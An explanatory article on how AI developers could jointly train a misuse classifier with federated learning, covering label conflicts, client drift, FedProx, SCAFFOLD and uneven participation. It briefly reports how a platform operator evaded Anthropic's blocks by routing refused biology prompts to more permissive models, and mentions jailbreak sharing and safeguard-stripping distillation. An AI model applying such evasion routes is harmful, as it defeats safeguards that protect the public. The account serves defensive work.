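# Training a shared misuse classifier across AI developers without pooling user conversations

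## Misuse classifiers, private logs and the idea of training together

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run misuse classifiers over their users' conversations. A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation is to be a prohibited use, such as writing malware or running a scam. Each lab trains its classifiers on its own traffic and cannot see what its rivals' users write. Federated learning, in which several parties train one model while each keeps its data on its own systems, would let labs build such a classifier together. It is an open question whether the shared classifier would work reliably, because labs have different users, prohibit different things and can leave the collaboration at any time.

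### Scores, thresholds and labels

A classifier is a function *f* with parameters *w*, the numbers that training adjusts. It maps a text *x* to a score *s* = *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) between 0 and 1. A classifier with several categories returns one score for each, for example 0.02 for biological weapons and 0.85 for fraud.

Each lab chooses a threshold *τ* and acts whenever *s* > *τ*. It can block the reply, send the conversation to a reviewer or investigate the account, and it may set a separate threshold for each action. Suppose two labs run the same classifier and a conversation scores 0.7. A lab with a threshold of 0.5 acts on it, while a lab with a threshold of 0.9 lets it pass. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent users, so each lab's choice depends on which mistake it considers worse. Labs that train together can therefore share *f*<sub>w</sub> while each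 keeps its own *τ*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed one such classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. In preliminary testing, it separated concerning from benign conversations about nuclear matters with 96% accuracy. Anthropic runs it on Claude's traffic.

To train a classifier, a lab needs texts already labelled "misuse" or "benign". Human reviewers produce some labels by comparing conversations with the lab's usage policy. Automated judges, which are language models given the policy in their instructions, produce others. They are cheap, but if the policy is unclear they repeat the same error thousands of times. Labs can also take examples of misuse from the conversations of banned accounts. Anthropic, for instance, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between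 March 2025 and March 2026. But a ban applies to a whole account, and much of what the user typed may have been harmless. Enforcement also labels only the misuse that the lab caught. If the lab treats the rest of its logs as "benign", the classifier learns to classify the misuse it missed as harmless.

Even a careful reviewer cannot always tell from a text alone whether it is part of misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of threat activity falls in a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website, which are harmless or harmful depending on what the user does next. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in an actor's behaviour over time. Any classifier that scores single conversations has the same limit as the reviewer, whoever trains it.

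### What one lab can see

People who misuse AI models often use several. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that in the cases OpenAI had uncovered by October 2025, attackers typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out the plan.

A more recent case shows how this affects a lab's training data. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the transmissibility and immune evasion of the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and evaded Anthropic's regional blocks. Its developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude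 would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later set the platform to route biology prompts to more permissive models. This setup included a test that failed if a prompt of the kind Claude rejects still reached Claude.

This is a problem for anyone training a classifier. As Anthropic's classifier improves, fewer such requests arrive at Anthropic and more go to labs that may have no labels for them. Those labs then hold the examples, while the knowledge needed to interpret them stays at Anthropic.

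A shared classifier could help with that, but it would do much less against a fraud that Anthropic describes in the same report. A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps, on which over 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a small model from another provider suggested replies to hired workers, and an image-editing model made the profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed the deception, so a classifier that scores conversations would find little evidence of it, however many labs trained it. Anthropic passed the details directly to the other providers, and in such cases an account name or a web domain is probably more useful than a more accurate classifier score.

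Some misuse happens where no lab can monitor it. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own systems, where no American lab has a classifier.

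Anthropic calls its cases notable and novel rather than typical. They establish that actors move between services and leave open how many do.

### Why the conversations stay where they are

No lab is known to pool its logs with those of other labs, though that would be the obvious remedy. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, quarrels and unfinished work under one company's terms, and giving those conversations to five competitors would change what the users agreed to.

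Some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the lab does not keep their prompts and replies. The lab therefore cannot pool those conversations or train on them later by any method, federated or not. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

Logs are also commercially sensitive because they contain the responses of the lab's own model. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, describes how developers can use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", to transfer the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Labs' terms of service forbid outsiders from doing this at scale. A pooled archive of conversations would be excellent training data for distillation.

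### What labs exchange today

Labs share some information about misuse. OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z" in 2024, and the next year it used a published Anthropic report to link the same actor to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. Sharing information through published reports is slow, and anyone can read them.

A private channel runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks from the most advanced models. The announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories:

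- **Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws**: for instance jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), adversarial inputs and data poisoning.
- **Threats**: attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including information about likely actors, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern**: what frontier models can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberattacks and autonomous action.

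The scope is deliberately narrow, centring on national security and public safety, so much of what a misuse classifier looks for, including romance scams, is at its edge or outside it. Recipients may use what they receive only for the safety and security purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Two of these are relevant to classifiers: improving systems that detect potential misuse, and generating synthetic data to fine-tune models against known safety gaps. So it seems that a member may already turn a rival's jailbreak report into training examples for its own classifier, by hand and one report at a time.

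The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reported that in the first year of the agreement, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop practice documents and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts in cybersecurity and biology, meaning prompts that could serve a defender or an attacker. Its May 2026 brief credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document counts the items exchanged or the misuse caught, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation by Chinese competitors.

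The Forum has few members, and Just Security points out that they include neither SpaceXAI nor any startup. The Forum plans a pilot with other frontier developers, but antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on that law.

Labs also share finished tools. At a child-safety hackathon described in the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026), OpenAI helped other companies test and apply its classifiers. Companies that adopt such a classifier benefit from what OpenAI has already learned, but the arrangement does not itself train the classifier on their traffic.

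### Federated learning, with phones and with companies

Federated learning would supply that missing return flow. A server sends every participant a copy of the shared model. Each participant trains its copy on its own labelled data and sends back an update, the change in the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and sends out the improved model for the next round. The conversations never leave the lab that holds them, but the updates are computed from them and can reveal some of their content.

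As of early December 2026, no rival AI labs are publicly known to have trained a misuse classifier in this way. Researchers have tried federated training on related problems, such as spotting grooming in chats and moderating posts on small social networks. Any claim about a federation of labs is an inference from such experiments, from mathematical results or from simple arithmetic.

The best-known federations consist of phones. Google uses federated learning to improve next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard without sending people's text conversations to its central servers, according to the trade site Built In. Such a federation can have millions of phones, and losing one to a dead battery has no noticeable effect because so many others are similar to it.

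A federation of labs would have perhaps five to ten members. With six labs of equal weight, each supplies a sixth of every average. If one misses a round, each remaining lab's share rises to a fifth, and the average loses whatever only the absent lab sees. A faulty or malicious update also carries a sixth of the weight, compared with a millionth for one phone in a federation of a million. Small federations give less privacy too, because any member that sees the average can subtract its own contribution. The remainder reveals almost nothing about any one phone among a million, but with six labs it is the sum of five known competitors' updates, and with two it is exactly the other lab's update.

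However, a lab has dependable machines, a legal department and far more data than a phone. It can take part in nearly every round, store information between rounds and sign a contract that sets out the consequences of not taking part. The other labs also know its identity, which makes bad behaviour easier to punish.

### How the labs' data differ

With so few members, no lab's data is a random sample of the whole, and what averaging can achieve depends on how the labs differ. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed".

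**Traffic and base rates.** Labs can differ both in the kind of text they see and in their base rate, the share of traffic that is misuse. One lab may serve mostly programmers and another mostly people looking for company. As an illustration, a classifier might, at some threshold, catch 96% of misuse and wrongly flag 4% of benign conversations. In a million conversations where 1 in 100 is misuse, it would flag 9,600 cases of misuse and 39,600 benign conversations, so about one flag in five would be correct. Where 1 in 10,000 is misuse, it would flag 96 cases of misuse and 39,996 benign conversations, so about one flag in 418 would be correct. If the score is meant as a probability of misuse, the same text should score lower at the lab where misuse is rarer.

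A label set is the list of categories that a lab's reviewers or automated judges can assign. One lab may have a category for romance scams, a second may file them under fraud, and a third may never have asked its reviewers to look for them. The third lab's data has no label for romance scams, and a training program that treats the missing label as a "no" will push scores down on real scams.

**Conflicting labels.** Labs can also use the same category name but give the same text opposite labels. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to keep known weapons of catastrophic potential away from novices, so it deliberately let through most of the work in two projects on novel toxins, which might yield painkillers or poisons. A stricter lab could reasonably label those conversations as biological misuse. If half the labels on a text are 1 (misuse) and half are 0 (not misuse), the standard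 training objective, log loss, is lowest at a score of 0.5, which matches neither lab's label. More data will not resolve this, because the labs disagree about the rule, not the facts. Differences in traffic are differences in *P*(*x*), the distribution of texts, while conflicting labels are differences in *P*(*y* | *x*), the distribution of labels *y* for a given text *x*.

These differences affect whether a shared classifier can be stable, in two senses. *Stable training* means that the process settles on one model regardless of which labs take part in which rounds. *Stable scores* means that a given score keeps its meaning from one version of the model to the next. A federation can have either without the other. For example, training might settle on a new version whose scores are all slightly higher than before. A lab that had set its threshold at 0.8 to send 1,000 conversations a day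 to its reviewers could then be sending them 5,000, even though its users' behavior hadn't changed.

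## How federated averaging works when every lab's data differ

Federated averaging (FedAvg) is the most widely used federated training method. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google designed it for phones with slow connections (*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, 2016). To reduce communication, each participant takes many training steps between exchanges. When the participants' data differ, those extra steps move the shared model away from the best one, and in simple cases a short calculation gives the size of the error.

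### The objective and one round of training

Suppose *N* labs take part and lab *k* has *n*<sub>k</sub> labelled conversations. Its loss *F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*) is the average penalty, normally log loss, that a classifier with parameters *w* incurs on them. The federation looks for the parameters that minimise a weighted sum of the labs' losses:

*F*(*w*) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>1</sub>(*w*) + *p*<sub>2</sub>*F*<sub>2</sub>(*w*) + … + *p*<sub>N</sub>*F*<sub>N</sub>(*w*)

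The weights *p*<sub>k</sub> are positive and add up to 1. In these symbols, one round of FedAvg runs as follows:

1. **Broadcast.** The server sends out the current model, *w*<sub>t</sub>.
2. **Local training.** Starting from *w*<sub>t</sub>, each lab takes *K* training steps. In each step it computes the gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction: *w*<sub>k</sub> ← *w*<sub>k</sub> − *η*∇*F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*<sub>k</sub>). The number *η* is the step size. In practice the lab estimates the gradient from a small random batch of conversations.
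3. **Return.** Each lab sends back its update, *w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>.
4. **Weighted average.** The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old model, which gives *w*<sub>t+1</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*w*<sub>k</sub>.

If each lab takes a single step on all its data before averaging, the result is exactly one step of gradient descent on *F*. If the labs are weighted in proportion to their data, this trains the same model as pooling their conversations would. Taking more local steps lets the labs exchange updates less often. In experiments by McMahan and colleagues, this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with one step per round.

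Averaging the parameters of neural networks is risky, because two networks can do the same job with quite different parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and averaged them. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but it had a lower loss than either network when they had started from the same ones. Labs therefore can't just average the classifiers they already run. They would have to agree on one architecture and one starting model, and FedAvg then gives them all the same model at the start of every round.

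### How much each lab counts

McMahan and colleagues set *p*<sub>k</sub> = *n*<sub>k</sub>/*n*, where *n* is the total number of examples, so every example counts equally. Suppose one lab holds 90% of the labelled conversations and five others hold 2% each. The large lab then has 90% of the weight in every average. If a kind of fraud appears at only one of the small labs, learning to detect it would reduce the average loss very little. Equal weights would give each lab a sixth, but each conversation at a small lab would then count 45 times as much as one at the large lab, including any that were mislabelled.

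*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), which trained a model across hospitals, warns that weighting participants by data volume can bias the model towards the dominant source. *FedVG* (2026) argues that such weights are reasonable when participants' data are alike, since more data then usually gives a better local model, but that this link can fail when the data differ. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) compared equal weights with data-size weights on Pets, an image dataset, and found that equal weights raised accuracy by 1.37 percentage points, with a gain in all ten repetitions. A more elaborate method of reweighting the updates gained only 0.52 points. But the smaller half of the participants already held 43.4% of the weight under the data-size rule, so the imbalance was mild compared with the one between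 a market leader and a startup.

Labs also partly choose how much data they have. With automated judges, a lab can label as many benign conversations as it likes, and under data-size weights each batch would give it more influence. A federation could avoid this by fixing the weights in advance, perhaps in proportion to the square root of volume. In the example above, that would give the large lab about 57% and each small lab about 9%.

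Other methods set the aggregation weights during training. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (2026) learns them, and *FedVG* computes them from how the local models behave on a shared validation set. A misuse validation set would need labels that all the labs accept. The Frontier Model Forum's evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts might work for cybersecurity and biology, but they would not help with romance scams.

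Differences in the number of local steps can distort the weights the labs agree on. McMahan and colleagues had each participant make a fixed number of passes over its data, so a lab with ten times the data takes ten times as many steps. If it also has ten times the weight, its influence can approach a hundred times that of the smaller lab. *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020) analyses this error and proposes FedNova, which corrects for the number of steps each participant took. Labs could instead agree to take the same number of local steps, *K*.

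### Client drift with two labs

Even with equal weights and equal numbers of steps, local training can lead to the wrong model. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) call the cause "client-drift" in *SCAFFOLD*. Local training moves each participant's model towards the optimum for its own data, and the average of these movements does not generally point to the optimum for all participants together.

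Suppose two labs of equal weight train a model with a single parameter *w*. Each lab's loss is ½*a*(*w* − *u*)², where *u* is the value the lab would choose alone and the curvature *a* sets how quickly the loss rises as *w* moves away from *u*. Lab A has *a* = 1 and *u* = 0. Lab B has *a* = 4 and *u* = 100, perhaps because the parameter concerns a kind of scam that is common in its traffic. The gradients, *w* for lab A and 4(*w* − 100) for lab B, cancel at the true optimum, *w* = 80. This is closer to lab B's choice because lab B's loss rises faster.

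If the labs run FedAvg with a step size of 0.1 and one local step per round, lab A moves from *w* to 0.9*w* and lab B moves from *w* to 0.6*w* + 40. The average, 0.75*w* + 20, equals *w* only when *w* is 80, so training settles at the right value.

With ten local steps, lab A multiplies its distance from 0 by 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.349, and lab B multiplies its distance from 100 by 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.006. If the shared model starts a round at 80, the best shared value, lab A moves it to 27.9 and lab B moves it to 99.9. The average is 63.9, so the round makes the model worse. Later rounds settle near 60.4. With enough local steps, each lab reaches its own optimum, and the server averages 0 and 100 to get 50.

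| Local steps per round | Training settles at | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 60.4 | 2,480 |
| Very many | 50 | 3,125 |

When labs take many local steps before averaging, the average loses information about how steeply each lab's loss rises away from its optimum. After a single step, lab B's larger gradient still produces a larger update. But once both labs have reached their optima, the models they return don't show that lab B's loss rises four times as steeply.

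Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives a formula for the point where such training settles. For losses with one parameter, and with weights added, it reads:

*w*<sub>∞</sub> = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*C*<sub>k</sub>*u*<sub>k</sub> / Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>*C*<sub>k</sub>, where *C*<sub>k</sub> = 1 − (1 − *ηa*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>K</sup>

The true optimum has the same form with *a*<sub>k</sub> in place of *C*<sub>k</sub>. When *K* = 1, *C*<sub>k</sub> equals *ηa*<sub>k</sub>, so the step size cancels and the two formulas agree. With ten steps, *C* is 0.651 for lab A and 0.994 for lab B, so lab B counts about 1.5 times as much as lab A instead of four times. If the curvatures are equal, all the *C*<sub>k</sub> are equal and there is no drift for any number of steps, however far apart the labs' optima are. For example, two labs that both have *a* = 1 settle at the true optimum of 50.

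Drift also makes training look better than it is. Starting from 0, the ten-step version reaches 60.1 after three rounds, within half a point of where it will settle, while the one-step version reaches only 46.3. A lab that judges training by whether the model has stopped changing would prefer the ten-step version. *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles, 2021) explains why speed and error go together. For quadratic losses like these, taking several local steps is equivalent to minimising a different, "surrogate" loss, which can be easier to minimise but matches the true loss less well.

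The problem also arises in models with many parameters. Pathak and Wainwright (2020) prove in *FedSplit* that when participants take several local steps, training generally settles at a point that does not minimise the overall loss, even if everyone takes part and computes exact gradients. In a simulation with 25 participants and 100 parameters, all the versions with several local steps stopped short of the optimum, although every participant's data came from the same distribution. An exception is when all participants share an optimum, but then, as Pathak and Wainwright point out, they would have little reason to train together.

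If the labs train only the classifier's last layer, by logistic regression on features that a fixed language model computes, differences in traffic usually cause more drift than differences in labels. The curvature of log loss depends on the texts and their current scores but not on the labels. Two labs with the same traffic and opposite labels therefore have the same curvature, so they cause little drift even though they disagree about the optimum. Labs with different traffic usually have different curvatures. Patel separates the two kinds of difference in a similar way for linear regression. The corrections below can therefore remove much of the error due to different traffic but cannot settle a dispute about labels.

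### What theory guarantees

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, prove that FedAvg can reach the true optimum if the step size shrinks over time. They make four assumptions:

- **Smoothness:** the curvature of each lab's loss never exceeds a limit *L*.
- **Strong convexity:** each loss curves upwards everywhere by at least *μ* > 0, like a bowl, so it has exactly one minimum.
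- **Bounded noise:** the variance of the gradient that lab *k* estimates from a random batch is at most *σ*<sub>k</sub>².
- **Bounded gradients:** the average squared length of these estimated gradients is at most *G*².

Suppose all labs attend and the step size after *t* steps is 2/(*μ*(*γ* + *t*)), where *γ* is the larger of 8*L*/*μ* and *K*. After *T* local steps per lab, the expected gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss is at most

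(*L*/*μ*) / (*γ* + *T* − 1) × (2*B*/*μ* + ½*μγD*²), with *B* = Σ *p*<sub>k</sub>²*σ*<sub>k</sub>² + 6*L*Γ + 8(*K* − 1)²*G*²

*D*² is the expected squared distance between the starting model and the optimum. For large *T*, the bound falls in proportion to 1/*T*, written *O*(1/*T*), so ten times as many steps cut it to about a tenth. The three parts of *B* reflect batch noise, differences between labs, and local training. The quantity Γ is the lowest overall loss minus the weighted average of the lowest losses the labs could each reach alone. In the two-lab example, Γ is 2,000 because each lab could reach zero loss alone.

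The bound also shows why there is a best number of local steps. Taking few steps per round requires many rounds, but the last term of the bound grows with the square of *K* − 1. Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that as *K* grows, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy first falls and then rises.

They also construct a problem in which any fixed step size leaves the model away from the optimum, by a distance of at least order (*K* − 1)*η*. The formula for *C*<sub>k</sub> shows where this comes from. For a small step size,

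*C*<sub>k</sub> ≈ *Kηa*<sub>k</sub> × (1 − ½(*K* − 1)*ηa*<sub>k</sub>)

The factor *Kη* is the same for every lab and cancels. The bracket differs between labs by an amount of order (*K* − 1)*η*, and running more rounds does not remove this difference. In the two-lab example with ten local steps, the result is 60.4 with a step size of 0.1, 77.8 with 0.01, and 79.8 with 0.001.

A neural classifier does not satisfy the central assumption, strong convexity, which implies a single best set of parameters. Swapping two of the classifier's internal units changes its parameters but not its scores, so more than one set can be best. The smoothness assumption may also fail, since some common networks have losses with kinks. A lab can enforce bounded gradients by clipping large ones, but that changes the algorithm. Li, Yang and colleagues also analyse plain gradient steps, whereas labs usually train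 language models with adaptive methods such as AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that does not assume convexity. If the participants' gradients do not differ too much, FedAvg can approach a point where the overall gradient is near zero, though that point may not be the best model. The full theorem does cover logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, so it would apply to labs that train only a last layer on fixed features. Even then, the theorem concerns the loss on the labs' labelled data and does not establish that the labels are right.

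### Fewer steps and smaller steps

The simplest correction is to average more often. This is slow on phones, for which McMahan and colleagues assumed an upload speed of 1 megabyte per second or less. For example, a classifier with a billion parameters at two bytes each produces a 2-gigabyte update, which would take such a phone over half an hour to send. A data centre with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it in 1.6 seconds. Ten thousand rounds, each with a download and an upload, would need about nine hours of transmission.

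Labs have much less reason than phones to take many local steps, and taking only one step per round eliminates drift. But every lab's machines would have to be ready at the same moment thousands of times, and privacy would be weaker because each round gives the server another update to study. Patel shows that local steps beat ordinary training with frequent averaging only if the participants' loss functions have similar curvature. Labs with very different traffic may therefore gain little by averaging less often.

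A decaying step size needs no extra messages or storage, but it slows training. It also suits training that has an end better than a classifier that must keep learning. When a new kind of scam appears, a classifier with a tiny step size learns slowly, and raising the step size brings the drift back. Changing the step size can also make scores less stable. In the two-lab example, a new version trained with a different step size would settle at a different point even if neither lab's data had changed.

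### FedProx

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, propose FedProx, which penalises each participant for moving far from the shared model. Lab *k* minimises *F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*) + (*λ*/2)‖*w* − *w*<sub>t</sub>‖², so its local step becomes

*w*<sub>k</sub> ← *w*<sub>k</sub> − *η*[∇*F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*<sub>k</sub>) + *λ*(*w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>)]

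The added "proximal" term works like a spring, and *λ* is its stiffness. With *λ* = 0, the step is the same as in FedAvg.

FedProx reduces drift but does not remove it, and Pathak and Wainwright prove that it also generally settles at the wrong point. If the two labs in the example solve their penalised problems completely, training settles at 61.5 for *λ* = 1, 75.9 for *λ* = 10 and 79.5 for *λ* = 100. But a larger *λ* also makes each round's movement smaller, so cutting the distance to the final value to a tenth takes about 11 rounds with *λ* = 10 and about 94 with *λ* = 100.

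Li, Sahu and colleagues report that FedProx improved test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in highly heterogeneous settings. Part of that gain may come from FedProx keeping unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg discards, so labs with dependable machines would probably gain less. FedProx would add almost no communication for them, and its main burden is choosing *λ*.

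### SCAFFOLD

SCAFFOLD, the method of Karimireddy and colleagues, corrects the direction of every local step. Each lab stores a control variate *c*<sub>k</sub>, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these, *c*. The local step is

*w*<sub>k</sub> ← *w*<sub>k</sub> − *η*[∇*F*<sub>k</sub>(*w*<sub>k</sub>) − *c*<sub>k</sub> + *c*]

The lab thus subtracts the pull of its own data and adds the average pull of all the labs' data. After local training, it updates *c*<sub>k</sub> either by computing its gradient at the shared model, which requires another pass over its data, or by reusing the steps it has just taken: *c*<sub>k</sub> ← *c*<sub>k</sub> − *c* + (*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>k</sub>)/(*Kη*). It then sends the server its model update and the change in *c*<sub>k</sub>.

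At the true optimum of 80, lab A's gradient is 80 and lab B's is −80, so they average to zero. Once the control variates have these values, both corrected gradients are zero and neither lab changes *w*. If the labs recompute the control variates at each new shared model, ten local steps per round take *w* from 0 to 90.0, then 78.8, then 80.2, so SCAFFOLD removes the error while keeping the speed of local training.

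Karimireddy and colleagues tested the methods on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They divided it among 100 participants, with 20 taking part in each round, and counted the rounds that logistic regression needed to reach 50% accuracy. In the first setting, they sorted the data by character, so participants saw very different characters. In the second, 10% of each participant's data was a random sample of the whole collection.

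| Method | Passes over local data per round | Rounds, sorted data | Rounds, 10% shared mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step per round | 1 | 317 | 365 |
| FedAvg | 1 | 258 | 74 |
| FedAvg | 5 | 428 | 34 |
| FedAvg | 20 | Over 1,000 | 18 |
| FedProx | 5 | Over 1,000 | 794 |
| SCAFFOLD | 1 | 77 | 62 |
| SCAFFOLD | 5 | 152 | 20 |
| SCAFFOLD | 20 | 266 | 11 |

SCAFFOLD was the fastest in both settings. FedProx did badly, though Karimireddy and colleagues fixed its penalty at 1 and note that tuning might help. A small overlap in the data changed FedAvg's results the most. Extra local training made FedAvg slower on sorted data but much faster with a 10% shared mix. SCAFFOLD's advantage shrank with a small neural network, where SCAFFOLD reached 80.1% accuracy on sorted data, against 78.7% for FedAvg and 76.6% for one step per round.

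*Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (Ying, Li and Yang, 2025) points out that the method doubles communication, because a control variate has as many numbers as the model. Each participant must also keep its control variate between rounds, which is easy for a lab. If a lab misses rounds, its control variate goes out of date.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

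In theory, SCAFFOLD should be strictly better than FedAvg because its speed does not depend on how much the participants' data differ. *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization* (2026) reports that SCAFFOLD performs worse in deep learning than the theory predicts, and that practitioners still prefer FedAvg. The paper links this gap to the "edge of stability", a regime in which the curvature of a network's loss rises to about the highest value at which training is stable for the given step size.

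*Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (2026) ran SCAFFOLD without tuning it and got poor results on images but good results on text. Training collapsed in all five runs on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and in four of five on the handwriting dataset FEMNIST. On a dataset of Shakespeare's text, SCAFFOLD was the most accurate method tested, 4.77 points ahead of the paper's own method. The paper attributes the collapses to participants that joined only about one round in ten and took many training steps when they did. Labs could avoid both conditions by joining more rounds and taking fewer steps in each.

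*RegionFed* (2026) reports worse results from training T5-Small, a language model with 60.5 million parameters, to interpret shoppers' queries. SCAFFOLD scored 8.73%, while plain local training scored 88.84%, and methods with a proximal term were unstable too. Changing the optimiser or clipping the gradients did not help. *RegionFed* concludes that proximal terms are fundamentally incompatible with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Results from one small model on one task cannot establish that, but they are a good reason to test a correction on the actual classifier before adopting it.

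*ILoRA* (2025) uses control variates with AdamW and applies them to low-rank adapters, small sets of added parameters that a lab trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. The labs then have fewer parameters to exchange, and the control variates are smaller too. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) shows that SCAFFOLD, when run with noisy gradients as it commonly is, speeds up in proportion to the number of participants, though this benefit is limited with six labs.

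A slightly earlier correction may suit labs better because it needs no stored control variates. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) proposes running FedAvg twice with different step sizes and combining the results so that the largest part of the drift cancels. In the two-lab example with ten local steps, a step size of 0.01 leads to 77.80 and a step size of 0.005 leads to 78.91. Doubling the second result and subtracting the first gives 80.02. The method doubles the computation, which a large company could manage for a classifier. It is riskier with neural networks because the two runs may end in different minima, in which case the combined result means little.

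For a first attempt by a few labs, averaging frequently with every lab taking part seems the safest choice, since it removes drift without adding new components that might fail. But removing drift does not benefit every lab. Going from ten local steps to one moves the two-lab model from 60.4 to the true optimum of 80, which lowers lab B's loss from 3,134 to 800 but raises lab A's from 1,825 to 3,200. The number of local steps therefore affects how much each lab's data count, as the averaging weights do, though less visibly. Labs negotiating those weights would need to agree on the number of local steps *K* and the learning rate *η* at the same time.

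## What happens when labs miss rounds

Frequent averaging with every lab present avoids client drift, but labs will miss rounds. How much harm this does depends partly on how often they are absent, and more on whether some labs are absent more than others and what their users are doing at the time. Absence can take four forms:

- **Random sampling.** The server picks a few participants at random for each round. This is normal with millions of phones, but a server with six labs has little reason to do it.
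- **Irregular absence.** Labs miss rounds for reasons of their own, such as a failed machine or an overworked review team, and some miss more than others.
- **Absence linked to the data.** A lab withdraws because of what is happening in its traffic. During a serious incident its lawyers may stop all outside exchange, just when its logs hold the most about a new kind of misuse.
- **Permanent exit.** A lab leaves and never sends another update.

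### Why unequal attendance changes the result

In the client drift example, lab A's optimum was 0 and lab B's was 100. If both losses instead have a curvature of 1, there is no drift and the best shared value is 50, so any other result must come from labs missing rounds.

The server averages whatever updates arrive. If lab A attends each round with probability *q*<sub>A</sub> and lab B, independently, with probability *q*<sub>B</sub>, the model's expected value settles at

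100 × *q*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>/2) / (*q*<sub>A</sub> + *q*<sub>B</sub> − *q*<sub>A</sub>*q*<sub>B</sub>)

The numerator combines two cases. Lab B attends alone with probability *q*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>) and then supplies the whole average. Both labs attend with probability *q*<sub>A</sub>*q*<sub>B</sub>, and lab B then supplies half. The denominator is the probability that at least one lab attends, since an empty round changes nothing.

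If lab A always attends and lab B attends half the time, training settles at 25 instead of 50. *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this bias with the same two optima. In its example, lab A attends half the time, and training settles at 13.6 if lab B attends one round in ten and at 75 if lab B always attends. When both attend half the time, training settles at 50, so absence does no lasting damage here as long as both labs miss rounds equally often.

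Absences add noise even when both labs miss rounds equally often. If the server tosses a coin each round to decide which lab trains, the model's expected value is 50, but each round moves it towards one lab's optimum or the other's. With one local step of size 0.1, the standard deviation of the model's value is about 11.5. A step size of 0.01 reduces that to about 3.5. Smaller steps also reduce the noise when lab B attends half as often as lab A, but the model then stays closer to 25, which is the wrong value. More training doesn't correct this, because unequal attendance has changed the objective.

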